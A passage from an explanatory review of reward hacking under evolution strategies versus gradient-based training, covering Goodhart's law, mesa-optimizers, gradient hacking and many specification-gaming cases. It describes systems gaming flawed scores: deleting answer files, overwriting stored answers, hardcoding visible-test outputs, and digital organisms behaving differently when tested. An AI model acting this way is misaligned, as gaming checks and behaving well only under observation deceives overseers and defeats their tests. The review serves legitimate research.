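where α and β differ between the methods and depend on the proxy. Reinforcement learning used far more KL, both to improve the true score and to ruin it. Gao and colleagues warn against reading much into this, because a policy can move in directions that affect neither score. The random drift of evolution strategies could have this effect too.

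Sampling and reinforcement learning looked more alike at equal proxy scores. At modest proxy scores, sampling had the higher true score, meaning it came closer to the intended result. It lost this lead with further optimization, and reinforcement learning's true score peaked higher. This is direct evidence on how policies with equal proxy scores compare, although it concerns old models' answers, not randomly drawn weights.

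Sampling also appears safer partly because it is too weak to go very far. According to OpenAI, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true score began to fall, and best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples to reach the same distance. Reaching 20 nats would take more than a billion samples.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that methods that learn directly from human preferences, without a separate reward model, also over-optimised, and that the formula for reinforcement learning fitted their results well. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their theory, the gain in true reward grows at most with the square root of the KL divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons,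 whichever is smaller. Ten times as much data therefore supports only about 2.3 more nats of KL divergence.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-weight judge, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion weights and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable true reward followed the predicted curve almost equally well for best-of-n and for an idealised form of reinforcement learning (R² of 0.992 and 0.991 with the smallest proxy). This suggests that the information in the reward matters more than the choice between these two methods. However, the experiment doesn't compare sampling with climbing, because the idealised form only reweights answers that the original model has already produced. Aouad and colleagues leave actual training for future work. The nearest equivalent for evolution strategies is the experiment in which Qiu and colleagues rewarded language models for short answers.

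### Garrabrant's question

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, asked on a forum whether gradient descent makes Goodhart's law a bigger problem than random sampling does. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Garrabrant suspected that human approval is a good guide to randomly sampled plans, even when many are sampled, but a bad guide to plans that local search has optimised for approval. He proposed using random sampling and local search to find points with equally high proxy values, then comparing their true values.

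Two readers posted a simulation. The true value was a small neural network with three layers of 10 units, trained on 1,023 random data points. The proxy was a network of the same design, trained to imitate the first from 50 examples. They drew a million random points, then moved each one uphill on the proxy for 50 steps. Across ten repetitions, the climbed points fairly consistently had lower true values than random points with the same proxy value. The result reversed when they trained the proxy to match the true function's slopes instead of its values. As a check, they also took the point with the highest proxy value out of 100 random points. At equal proxy values, this did no worse than a single random draw, as expected, because the selection uses only the proxy value.

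Some simple algebra accounts for both results. Write the proxy as U = V + W, where V is the true value and W the error. For a random point with independent, normally distributed V and W, the share of an above-average proxy score that is real is on average

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(W)}$$

Gao and colleagues use this formula for the mildest form of Goodhart's law. A small step uphill on U gives a different split. If the slopes of V and W are unrelated, the real share of the gain is about

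$$\frac{|\nabla V|^2}{|\nabla V|^2+|\nabla W|^2}$$

Suppose the true value V and the error W vary by the same amount, but W varies over distances a third as long, so its slopes are three times as steep. Then half of a sampled point's excess score is real, compared with a tenth of a climber's gain. If the error is smoother than the true value, the climber's gain has the larger real share. A proxy that matches the true function at only 50 points may have badly wrong slopes between them, and training it on the true function's slopes corrects this.

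Garrabrant's examples of local search include drawing several points near the current one and keeping the best, so evolution strategies count as climbers. But they climb a smoothed version of the proxy, so when the proxy's errors are fine-grained, they might climb more safely than a method that follows the exact slope. The simulation did not include evolution strategies. Smoothing does not remove broad errors, such as the bonus for not falling that led the humanoids of Mania and colleagues to stand still.

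The main counterargument in the discussion was that climbing would be safer because intended solutions occupy broad basins. Rain that falls across the United States is far more likely to end up at the mouth of the Mississippi than in Death Valley, although Death Valley is lower, because much more land drains into the river. Climbing similarly favours solutions that can be reached from many starting points, while sampling finds each solution in proportion to the share of the search space it occupies. A working rocket design has many nearly working neighbours from which climbing can reach it. A design that wins approval by conveying a persuasive message to its assessor probably has few, since small changes would garble the message.

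Another participant pointed out that a narrow peak can have a broad base, so that climbing finds it easily and sampling almost never does. The standing humanoid is a hack that climbing can reach from many starting points, since most attempts to walk end in a fall. Neither side measured which case is typical of real rewards. The simulation tested only small random functions, and its points were inputs to those functions rather than the weights of a policy.

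### Goals that a search did not choose

A policy can also score well because it pursues a goal of its own that happened to agree with the reward during training. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) calls a trained network a mesa-optimizer if it carries out an optimisation itself, for example by comparing possible plans against an internal objective, and calls the process that trained it the base optimizer. Their objectives can differ, and the difference may become visible only after training.

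The paper's example of a base optimizer is biological evolution, which uses no gradients. Evolution varied genomes at random and kept those that reproduced. It produced brains that plan and pursue their own aims, which can conflict with reproduction, as when people use contraception. So random variation doesn't prevent inner goals from arising, though we can't tell from one example how often they do.

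Researchers disagree about which kinds of search favour planners with an objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization* argues that such a planner is a compact substitute for a long list of correct responses, and that training tends to favour simple algorithms. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* replies that this applies more to evolution than to gradient descent. A genome has to describe a whole brain in a small space, so evolution favours compact designs. Gradient descent sets every weight directly, and the network has a fixed amount of computation, so comparing many plans would leave less for producing good responses directly. The post gives the example of AlphaStar, a program that plays a complex strategy game very well and probably doesn't compare many options before each move.

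By this argument, evolution strategies are more like gradient descent than biological evolution, because they too adjust every weight directly and have no genome to keep short. A critic thought the post exaggerated the genome's role, since planning seems central to human abilities. The author attributed human success to culture instead. Neither trained networks to test this.

### Whether a model could influence its own training

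If a capable model had a goal of its own, it might behave during training in ways that preserve that goal, which researchers call gradient hacking. EleutherAI's *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking* describes the usual picture, in which an agent inside a larger network makes the network perform worse whenever the agent's goal isn't met, so that gradient descent ends up serving that goal. It describes this picture as confused. Supporters of gradient-free search hope to avoid the problem by not computing a gradient.

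*Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023), from the AI safety company Conjecture, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It argues that gradient descent leaves a hidden subsystem very little room to influence training. Gradient descent computes the effect of every weight on the loss and changes all the weights at once, including those that make up the subsystem and connect it to the rest of the network. It also ignores what happened earlier and what a larger change would do, so a subsystem cannot bargain with it or threaten it. A genetic algorithm, by contrast, selects whole networks, so a harmful part can survive alongside a useful mutation.

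This argument covers only supervised learning from data that the model cannot influence. In reinforcement learning, the model's actions become its training data, and Conjecture concedes that this gives the model another way to influence its training. Weight noise limits this influence because the program decides how the copies vary, but each copy still produces the behaviour that determines its score. Drawing each network independently removes the repeated influence, since a network affects only whether the search selects it. Even so, no method that uses only the score can distinguish a policy that behaves well from one that behaves well only during tests.

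Evolution strategies fall between gradient descent and genetic algorithms. On average, their update follows the smoothed gradient, so it pushes against every weight in any part of the network that lowers the score. With 30 copies and billions of weights, however, any single update is almost entirely random, so such a part could persist longer. Conjecture's argument relies on reasoning and on failed attempts to build a gradient hacker by hand. No experiment in this debate supports either the hope that gradient-free search prevents gradient hacking or the fear that it makes gradient hacking easier.

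### Whether both kinds of search find the same functions

The choice between sampling and climbing would matter much less if both usually found the same policies. Simple behaviours may correspond to more weight settings than complicated ones do. If so, both a random draw and gradient descent from a random start are more likely to produce a simple behaviour. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) reported early evidence that variants of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, find particular functions about as often as random sampling does.

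Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested this on a larger scale in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. They trained between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment to classify images, film reviews or radar signals into two classes. Two networks counted as the same function if they gave the same answers on a set of test examples. For each function, the researchers compared how often training found it with the probability that random weights would produce it, given that the network fits the training data. The two measures agreed closely, even though these probabilities ranged over hundreds of orders of magnitude. The smaller differences that remained depended on settings such as the batch size. The researchers calculated the probabilities with an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks, rather than by sampling weights.

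In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues repeatedly drew actual network weights at random until a network classified all its training examples correctly. This is feasible only with very little data, because random guesses match even 16 two-way labels only once in 65,536 attempts on average. The networks they found were about as accurate on new examples as networks trained with SGD.

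A later test weakened their result. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison with 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the starting weights that Chiang and colleagues had used, SGD averaged 83.6 per cent accuracy on new images and random sampling 82.8. But those weights were so large that SGD almost stopped learning as soon as it fitted the training images. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3 per cent, while sampling stayed about the same. SGD also improved almost all the networks that sampling had found, although they already fitted every training image. In this test, then, climbed solutions were closer to the intended function than sampled ones that fitted the training images equally well.

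In theory, randomly sampled solutions generalize well in some networks and poorly in others. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, studied networks that reconstruct a simple matrix from a few measurements. As the networks get wider, randomly sampled solutions become no better than a random guess that ignores the data, while gradient descent is known to do well. As purely linear networks get deeper, randomly sampled solutions approach perfect generalization. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, considered a large network of width W and depth D, and data that a small network of width w and depth d could explain. If one draws the large network's weights at random from all settings that fit n examples, its error rate on new examples is at most about wdWD/n, apart from logarithmic factors. This is because a small network can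 be built into a large one in an enormous number of ways, so networks that behave like the small one take up most of the available space.

Madhow and Wang also allow for wrong labels. If a share ε of the labels is wrong and the network must still fit them, its error rate elsewhere is at most about Wε, given enough data and depth. For a network 1,000 units wide, the bound is informative only if well under one label in a thousand is wrong. A flawed reward is usually a different problem, because it gives the wrong score to a whole class of behaviour rather than to a few scattered examples.

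The experiments with real networks all used correct labels, so they measured how well each search recovers the rule behind those labels. When the reward is flawed, a preference for simple functions can favour solutions that exploit the flaw. For example, standing still is simpler than walking, and if it earns nearly as much reward, random sampling will find it far more often.

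## Unintended solutions that evolutionary search has found

Evolutionary search uses no information about the task except the score. It therefore counts a candidate as successful even if its score comes from a bug in the simulator or a loophole in the scoring program, as with the walker that earns points by repeatedly tapping one foot on the floor.

Real searches have produced many such exploits. For decades researchers shared these stories by word of mouth, because papers usually describe only the final, repaired experiment. Lehman, Clune and colleagues asked practitioners for first-hand accounts and published 32 of them in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018).

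### Falling instead of walking

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, varying both their bodies and the small neural networks that drove their joints. He scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, hoping for limbs or snake-like movement. Instead, the search produced tall, stiff creatures that fell over. Falling turned their potential energy into speed, and some somersaulted to keep moving. Sims stopped this by letting each body settle before measuring its speed. In water, some creatures propelled themselves by twitching small body parts very fast, which made numerical errors in the simulator add up to extra energy.

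Peter Krcah later evolved creatures to jump, at first scoring them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but a few produced tall towers that never moved. Krcah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by whichever block had started lowest, so that a motionless tower would earn nothing. Some scores rose almost tenfold. When he watched the creatures, he saw one with a heavy head on a long thin pole. It kicked its foot off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air without a jump.

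### Passing the test

GenProg is a program that repairs other programs by mutating their code and keeping the versions that pass the most tests. MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg's repaired version always returned an empty list, which passed because it has no numbers out of order. In another experiment the tests compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. After several generations many programs suddenly had perfect scores, although they didn't work. One of them had deleted the answer files, and the scoring program gave full marks whenever a file was missing, so the whole population's scores rose and no longer distinguished good programs from bad.

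Charles Ofria's experiment comes closer to what worries safety researchers. He wanted to study how digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, withstand harmful mutations, which required stopping them from also evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The surviving organisms didn't copy themselves when they received those inputs, so the test never registered their speed.

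Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal environment, but copying rates still rose. The organisms had begun to perform the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time, and one that did so half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test. He finally succeeded by monitoring the organisms in their normal environment, tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

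These organisms had no plan and did not know they were being tested. When a filter deletes the fast copiers it detects, the ones it misses survive, and repeated selection fills the population with their descendants. Avoiding gradients therefore does not by itself prevent a population from evolving to behave well only when tested.

### The Qbert bug

*Back to Basics* describes a case much closer to modern policy training. It used a canonical evolution strategy, a design from the 1970s, to train networks with about 1.7 million parameters on eight Atari games. In each round, 798 noisy copies of the central network played one episode each, and the central network moved by a weighted average of the noise in the best 50. A copy's weight in that average depends only on its rank, so by the paper's formula the top copy gets about 8 per cent of the total, however large its lead.

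In Qbert, the player hops between platforms and should advance to the next level after completing them all. One trained network completed the first level and then hopped about seemingly at random. The game did not advance, but the platforms blinked and the score climbed to nearly a million before time ran out. Lehman and colleagues report that the previous record was about 24,000 and that even the developers of another version of the game had not known of this bug.

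The researchers trained three networks with the canonical strategy and three with their own reimplementation of the method of Salimans and colleagues. These are the average scores over 30 test episodes, from the best run to the worst:

| Run | Canonical strategy | Reimplemented OpenAI method |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 263,242 | 12,775 |
| Middle | 16,673 | 5,075 |
| Worst | 5,137 | 4,300 |

The average score of 263,242 comes almost entirely from eight of the 30 episodes, in which the network scored close to a million. It scored low in the other 22. The episodes differed only in their starting conditions.

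This hack failed from most starting points, so it counts against the hope that evolution strategies avoid fragile hacks in general. But the policy was fragile to changes in the game, not to changes in its weights, so the case doesn't show whether weight noise filters out hacks that depend on exact weights.

In a second Qbert exploit, which did not depend on a rare bug, the agent jumped off the edge when an enemy was close, and the enemy followed. The agent lost a life but gained enough points for killing the enemy to earn a new one, so it repeated this indefinitely instead of finishing the level.

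### Cheating a learned simulator

*World Models* (2018) measured the true score as well as the proxy, which anecdotes rarely include. It trained a neural network to imitate a scene from the video game Doom, in which monsters throw fireballs and the player's score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100. It then used CMA-ES to adjust the 1,088 weights of a controller that played only inside this imitation. In early experiments the controller moved in ways that kept the monsters from shooting or made fireballs vanish as they formed, neither of which works in the real game. The controller could also read the imitation's internal state, which gave it more to exploit than a player sees on the screen.

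As a remedy the researchers made the imitation more random by raising a setting called the temperature. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested it in the real game for 100 episodes:

| Temperature | Average score in the imitation | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

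Random play averages 210 in the real game, so the controllers with nearly perfect scores in the imitation had learned nothing useful. At a temperature of 0.10, the high score owed little to the controller, because the imitation monsters failed to shoot whatever it did and almost any policy would have scored well. At higher temperatures fireballs appeared and exploits became harder to find, but at 1.30 the imitation was so difficult that the controller learned less. Scores in the imitation fall steadily down the table, so the researchers had to test the controllers in the real game to find that 1.15 is the best setting.

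CMA-ES perturbs the weights throughout training, and this did not protect the controller. Noise in the environment did.

### Search over code

The most recent evidence comes from systems that evolve programs rather than weights. A language model trained with gradients writes each change, so the variation is not random. These systems show the effects of repeated selection under a flawed score when the mutations are chosen intelligently.

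Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve starts with a simple program and a user-supplied scoring function. Language models propose edits, the function scores the results, and the search builds on the programs that scored well. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments in three months. One mathematician reported a program that defined its own kind of list and changed what "length" meant for it. AlphaEvolve cannot edit the scoring function, but a program can determine what type of object the function scores. Bäuerle and colleagues describe reward hacking as a frequent failure but don't say how many experiments it occurred in.

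*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports a subtler loophole in the same system. If a problem requires a function to be positive everywhere, the scoring program can check only a finite set of points, so a candidate may violate the condition between those points and still pass. The search also exploited unreliable answers from cheap language models used in scoring.

FunSearch, an earlier system from the same company, produced programs that returned complex numbers where the scoring code expected ordinary ones. In another case, it found the correct answer in the computer's memory and changed it to make it easier to match. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports Alex Novikov, who worked on FunSearch, as saying that evolving code is probably more prone to reward hacking than evolving more restricted objects. These cases are therefore limited evidence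 about evolving weights. The walker's network can only output four torques, so it can exploit errors in the simulated physics, as Sims's creatures did, but it cannot overwrite its own score.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem on 30 programming tasks, from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The coding agents could see tests of single features but not tests that combined them. For example, a database might pass separate tests for joining tables and for grouping rows, then fail a query that does both. The paper calls the difference between the two pass rates the reward hacking gap. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests. The largest gap was 21 percentage points on tasks that take under 10,000 lines of code, and 100 points on tasks that take over 25,000.

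The typical gap between visible and hidden test scores stayed above zero throughout the search, and the gap in the most severe cases often grew as the search went on. The clearest example is a search for a C compiler, a program that translates C into machine instructions. The search had already produced a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. It finally selected a 2,900-line table of stored answers to the visible tests, which passed 97 per cent of those and none of the hidden ones. In an earlier study of code for graphics processors, which Zhao and colleagues include as an appendix, the share of tasks that improved on the visible measure but not in realistic use rose from 26.4 per cent after 10 steps to 57.8 per cent after 100.

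Deliberate exploits such as the table were rare. Most of the gap came from features that worked separately but not together, a fault also found in unfinished software, so "hacking" is a strong word for much of this. Stronger models had smaller gaps because more of their programs worked.

Selection by score was not the only cause of the gap. With the coding agent Claude Code, the gap was 43 to 48 points under all three search procedures, including one that repeatedly revised a single program and returned the last version regardless of its score. The agent ran the visible tests while it worked, so it could fit its code to them without outside selection. SpecBench is therefore better evidence about long optimisation against incomplete tests than about evolutionary search in particular.

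### Remedies and their limits

Researchers usually find the exploit, repair the simulator or the score, and run the search again. This often works in the end. Sims's creatures later evolved real ways of moving, and GenProg produced real repairs. But a patch removes only the exploit someone has noticed. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' well-tested model of the forces between atoms. The search placed all the atoms at the same point. The physicists patched the model, but the next run's result violated a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

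Evolutionary search can also find unintended solutions in physical hardware, where there is no simulator to patch. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which Bird and Layzell evolved circuits to produce a steady signal of 25,000 cycles per second. The circuits were scored on stability over only two thousandths of a second. One scored nearly perfectly, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. The circuit was a radio receiver that amplified signals from nearby computers.

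Changing the kind of score can do more to prevent unintended solutions than adjusting it. Rainbow Teaming is an evolutionary search for prompts that lead a language model to give unsafe answers. At first, it scored each prompt by the probability a classifier assigned to the answer being unsafe. The search found strange prompts whose safe answers the classifier misjudged as unsafe. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the researchers, says that a judge that compares answers with each other was harder to fool, but he gives no figures.

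Some teams use a language model to look for exploits. AlphaEvolve's interface uses one to check each experiment for known loopholes before it starts. Bäuerle and colleagues found this check useful, but new exploits still commonly emerged during the search. In the earlier study by Zhao and colleagues, the coding model reviewed its own history for signs of hacking each time its visible score improved. This cut the hacking rate on graphics code from 78.5 to 59.1 per cent, but raised it on a set of algorithm problems from 44.1 to 64.8 per cent.

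Hidden tests can detect exploits that the search score misses, as long as they play no part in the search. Once researchers choose among candidates by their scores on the hidden tests, those scores become part of the proxy. Hidden tests also have gaps. Zhao and colleagues examined another C compiler, which a language model had written under human supervision. It passed a standard suite of over 900 test programs but accepted many invalid programs that a C compiler should reject. The suite missed this because it contains only valid programs.

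Using more demanding tests during the search did not reliably narrow the gap. Tests that combined features cut it from 35 points to 9 on a database task, but richer tests raised it by 25 points on the C compiler. On several other tasks, more demanding tests made little difference.

### Comparison with gradient-trained agents

These examples don't show how often evolutionary search finds exploits. Lehman and colleagues advertised on mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose the ones they considered best. Nobody knows how many runs produced no exploit. Striking stories are overrepresented, which makes exploits look more common than they are, but researchers also fix many dull exploits without reporting them. The *World Models* table and SpecBench have systematic measurements, but neither compares evolution with gradient-based training.

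Gradient-trained agents have found similar unintended solutions. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a forum post that introduced a widely used collection, covers both reinforcement learning and evolutionary algorithms. Dharna and colleagues describe several cases that closely resemble the evolutionary ones. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent trained by reinforcement learning circled in a lagoon and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared, much as the Qbert agent kept killing the same enemy. It scored 20 per cent more than human players on average without finishing the race. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, agents exploited the physics engine to push ramps through solid walls.

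Dharna and colleagues go further, writing that the two kinds of training routinely find similar exploits. They compare a simulated humanoid that slid along on its hips, with its feet off the ground, to an evolved six-legged robot that walked on its elbows. This pair is weaker evidence than it looks, because both experiments deliberately searched for gaits with every possible amount of foot contact, including none, and the humanoid's training combined policy gradients with a search for new behaviour.

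The number of exploits recorded for a training method also depends on how many people use it and how well it explores, so counting them would not show whether evolutionary search or gradient-based training is more prone to exploits. In the dungeon game NetHack, one reinforcement learning agent had to find a character called the Oracle. It ate a monster that causes hallucinations, then waited until another monster looked like the Oracle, and succeeded 40 per cent of the time. Earlier methods had never found this trick, and the researchers suspected that theirs did because it explored better.

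Reinforcement learning researchers sometimes cap the reward for any single step in Atari games. *Back to Basics* did not, and it says this is partly why its agents pursued large bonuses at the expense of the main goal. A fair comparison of evolved and gradient-trained agents would train both on the same flawed reward, process scores the same way, and count every run.

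## Reward hacking in language models: evolution strategies against reinforcement learning

Qiu and colleagues came close to such a comparison when they trained one language model on the same flawed reward with both evolution strategies and GRPO. Some of the GRPO models learned to print nonsense, but none of the evolution strategies models did. In the version for the ICML 2026 machine learning conference, they claim "reduced susceptibility to reward hacking", and this experiment is still their only direct evidence.

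### The conciseness experiment

The aim was to make Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion weights, answer questions briefly. The reward for an answer y was

$$R = -\left|\mathrm{len}(y) - \mathrm{len}(s)\right|$$

where s is the shortest correct answer and len counts characters. Nothing in this formula depends on whether y is correct. For "Solve: 3 + 5 =", the answers "8" and "#" both earn the maximum of 0. Training used only two questions, this one and a question about whether penguins can fly (shortest answer "No"). Eight others, such as the capital of France, served as the test.

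Each method produced 30 answers per question at every update, for 1,000 updates, and the researchers ran every setting four times. For GRPO they tried eleven strengths β of the KL penalty, from 0 to 1. Evolution strategies had no penalty, and they tried three noise scales. They reported the settings with an average reward above 0.85, on a scale where 0 stands for −2,000 and 1 for a perfect score:

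| Method | Setting | Reward | KL divergence | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | β = 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | in some runs |
| GRPO | β = 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | in some runs |
| GRPO | β = 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | none |
| GRPO | β = 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | none |
| Evolution strategies | σ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | none |
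| Evolution strategies | σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | none |

The models that hacked the reward gave short answers made of meaningless symbols. Evolution strategies avoided this behavior without any feedback about how far the model had moved from the original model. The best evolution strategies setting matched the best GRPO setting on reward with about half the KL divergence, and evolution strategies' results varied much less from run to run.

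An early version of the paper already states that evolution strategies showed no reward hacking, and it marks hacking only in GRPO settings. An early forum summary nevertheless said that evolution strategies had also produced a couple of hacks, though far fewer than reinforcement learning. The summary gives no example and may rest on a misreading of the table. The later version of the paper keeps the same questions, settings and number of runs for this experiment. It adds an explanation of the reward scale and comparisons on other tasks, such as mathematics and Sudoku, none of which tests for hacking.

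### How far the result goes

The experiment did not directly measure the true score. Qiu and colleagues tracked reward and KL divergence, and took low divergence as a sign that the model still answered properly. But a model that names Tokyo as the capital of France gets the full reward, because Tokyo has as many letters as Paris. This answer exploits the reward just as "#####" does, and is harder to notice.

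It is also unclear whether evolution strategies pushed the reward as high as a hack would. A reward of 0.919 means that answers missed the target length by 162 characters on average, or about two sentences, although the most common reward was close to 1. A model that answered all eight test questions with a single symbol would score 0.999. The unhacked models therefore scored well below the hack on average, and further training might have closed the gap either by shortening real answers or by leading the models to the hack.

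The GRPO averages in the first two rows are hard to interpret because they leave out the hacked models, and Qiu and colleagues say only that GRPO hacked "sometimes" at these settings. The omission may also explain why the KL divergence is lowest where there was no penalty on it. With only four runs per setting, this could also be due to chance, since the difference between 0.813 and 1.591 is only about 1.9 standard errors. None of the eight evolution strategies runs across the two settings in the table hacked, but at 95 per cent confidence this is compatible with a hacking rate of up to 31 per cent.

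GRPO hacked the reward under aggressive settings. Its learning rate in the table, 5 × 10⁻⁶, was the highest of the four tried and five times the rate the researchers later used with a standard library on Countdown. At the two lowest rates, the models' rewards stayed close to those of the original model. GRPO reached high reward only with a high learning rate and a weak penalty, a combination that Qiu and colleagues say often broke the model. The conciseness results cover only one implementation of GRPO. The later version of the paper adds two more for Countdown, with default rather than tuned settings, but does not report them on the conciseness task.

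Cognizant, the company whose laboratory led the work, writes that reinforcement learning is prone to reward hacking "without careful constraints". Here a KL penalty of 0.0167 was enough to prevent it without visibly lowering reward. Someone using GRPO would have had to search for that value, and the right one probably differs between tasks. Evolution strategies avoid that search, which is convenient, but this is a weaker claim than that they resist reward hacking in general.

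### Noise at every token

Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations, and the first concerns where the noise enters. GRPO samples every token at random, so training gives the model many chances to produce a single token that happens to earn a high reward. Suppose the original model answers with one stray symbol once in 10,000 attempts. If each update uses both questions, training produces 60,000 answers, and the symbol would appear about six times even if its probability never changed. The first time it appears, the other 29 answers in its group may all be long. If they are about equally long, the one-symbol answer gets a z-score of 5.4, the highest possible in a group of 30, and GRPO raises the probability of that symbol.

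A single high scorer among 30 perturbed models gets the same z-score, but the program applies it to a noise vector with 7 billion entries, nearly all unrelated to the symbol. The update therefore promotes the hack far less precisely.

This is plausible, but greedy decoding could also explain the result. A perturbed model printed a stray symbol only if the noise made that symbol more likely than every sensible first word. GRPO samples its tokens, so the symbol had to come up only once by chance. Sampling tokens from the perturbed models too would show whether the protection comes from weight noise or from greedy decoding.

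The explanation also covers only hacks that a few tokens sampled by chance can trigger. A coding agent that rewrites a test file has to carry out a sequence of consistent steps, and weight noise is supposed to be good at exploring behaviour that stays consistent throughout an episode. Evolution strategies might therefore be more prone to such hacks than reinforcement learning.

### Whether hacks are fragile

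The second explanation is that a hack's score collapses under noise in the weights, so smoothing penalises it. It is hard to see why that would happen in the conciseness experiment, where a copy's reward depends only on the length of its answers. If noise turns "#" into "%", the reward stays the same, and it falls only if noise makes the answers longer. A model that prints one symbol for every question might well keep its reward under noise better than one that gives eight different correct answers. Qiu and colleagues did not report how perturbing their hacked models' weights changes the reward, and they write that direct evidence for their account of the reward landscape is still missing.

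The forum commenter who doubted that hacks are especially fragile argued more generally that whether a behaviour counts as a hack depends on what the designer wanted, and that neither the network nor the reward function contains this information. It would be odd if all the behaviours that designers happen to dislike shared a geometric property such as sensitivity to noise.

This seems right in general, though some hacks could still be fragile, such as one that depends on a single quirk of a learned reward model. The standing humanoids and falling towers of earlier experiments suggest that many crude exploits are not fragile.

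The size of the reward also matters. If an honest policy earns 1 in every noisy copy, and a hack earns 100 in 2 per cent of copies and nothing in the rest, the hack has the higher average. Smoothing protects best against hacks when honest behaviour can earn the maximum reward, as in the conciseness task and most pass-or-fail tests.

Another objection in the forum discussion was that the search will centre on a hack once it has sampled one. In the comment's example, one of 1,000 copies hacks and scores 100, while the others score 1. The centre of the search then moves more towards that copy than towards any other, so the next round should find the hack more easily.

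Under the update formula, the hacked copy gets a z-score of 31.6, and would get the same if it had scored a million. With the step length that Qiu and colleagues used in this experiment (α = σ/2), its contribution moves the centre 1.6 per cent of the way towards it. In a population of 30 copies, its z-score is 5.4 and its contribution moves the centre 9 per cent of the way.

Whether later rounds repeat a hack depends on how many weights it requires. Suppose the hack appears whenever the weights move more than 3.09σ in one particular direction, which happens in one copy in 1,000. After one copy in a population of 30 has shown it, the update raises the rate to about 2.6 copies in 1,000, and later hits raise it further. If the hack instead requires an exact combination of millions of weights, the next round's noise will be almost perpendicular to the noise that produced it, and the small step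 towards it barely makes it more likely to recur. A search can therefore centre on hacks that tolerate noise, but it will mostly lose the others. The objection is correct only if hacks tolerate noise, and this argument doesn't show whether they do.

Searches that select whole candidates have less protection from reward hacking. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, a 2026 paper on evolving programs, warns that one hack with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parents and spread through the population. In its method, a second agent inspects each program that passes evaluation, and programs that exploit the scoring cannot become parents. Evolution strategies could use a similar check and give flagged copies a low score.

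Noise also lowers the scores of honest solutions. Dailey and colleagues found that every noisy copy scored below the centre on Sudoku, and the same pattern occurs with other models, tasks and kinds of data. Having neighbours that score well therefore does not distinguish the solutions that evolution strategies find. The fragile-hack argument works only if noise lowers a hack's score more than that of an honest solution that scores the same without noise.

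### Flat solutions by other means

Two studies of gradient-based training support the idea that flat regions contain fewer hacks. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives a link between how flat an optimum is and how accurately the reward model predicts, at that optimum, which of two answers people prefer. It adds a penalty on the length of the gradient to ordinary reinforcement learning, which steers training towards flat optima. This reduced hacking of learned reward models and stopped models from exploiting a language model judge through the format of their answers. A related technique, periodically resetting the reference model, did better than a plain KL penalty.

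*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) studied image generators. Training on the original reward model raised its score while the images got worse by other measures. The paper's remedy was to take gradients from a flattened version of the reward model, and flattening over both its inputs and its weights worked best. Evolution strategies instead smooth over the policy's weights and leave the reward model unchanged. An evolved policy could therefore sit in a flat region of its own weights and still exploit a sharp error in the reward model, if policies with similar weights all give nearly the same answers.

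These results make the second explanation more credible, since flatness was associated with less hacking. They also weaken the case for giving up backpropagation, because a designer who wants flat solutions can train for them directly with backpropagation. Plain evolution strategies may not find solutions as flat as they could. *Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* describes ES-SAM, which adds an explicit preference for flat regions to evolution strategies and improves generalisation in mathematics.

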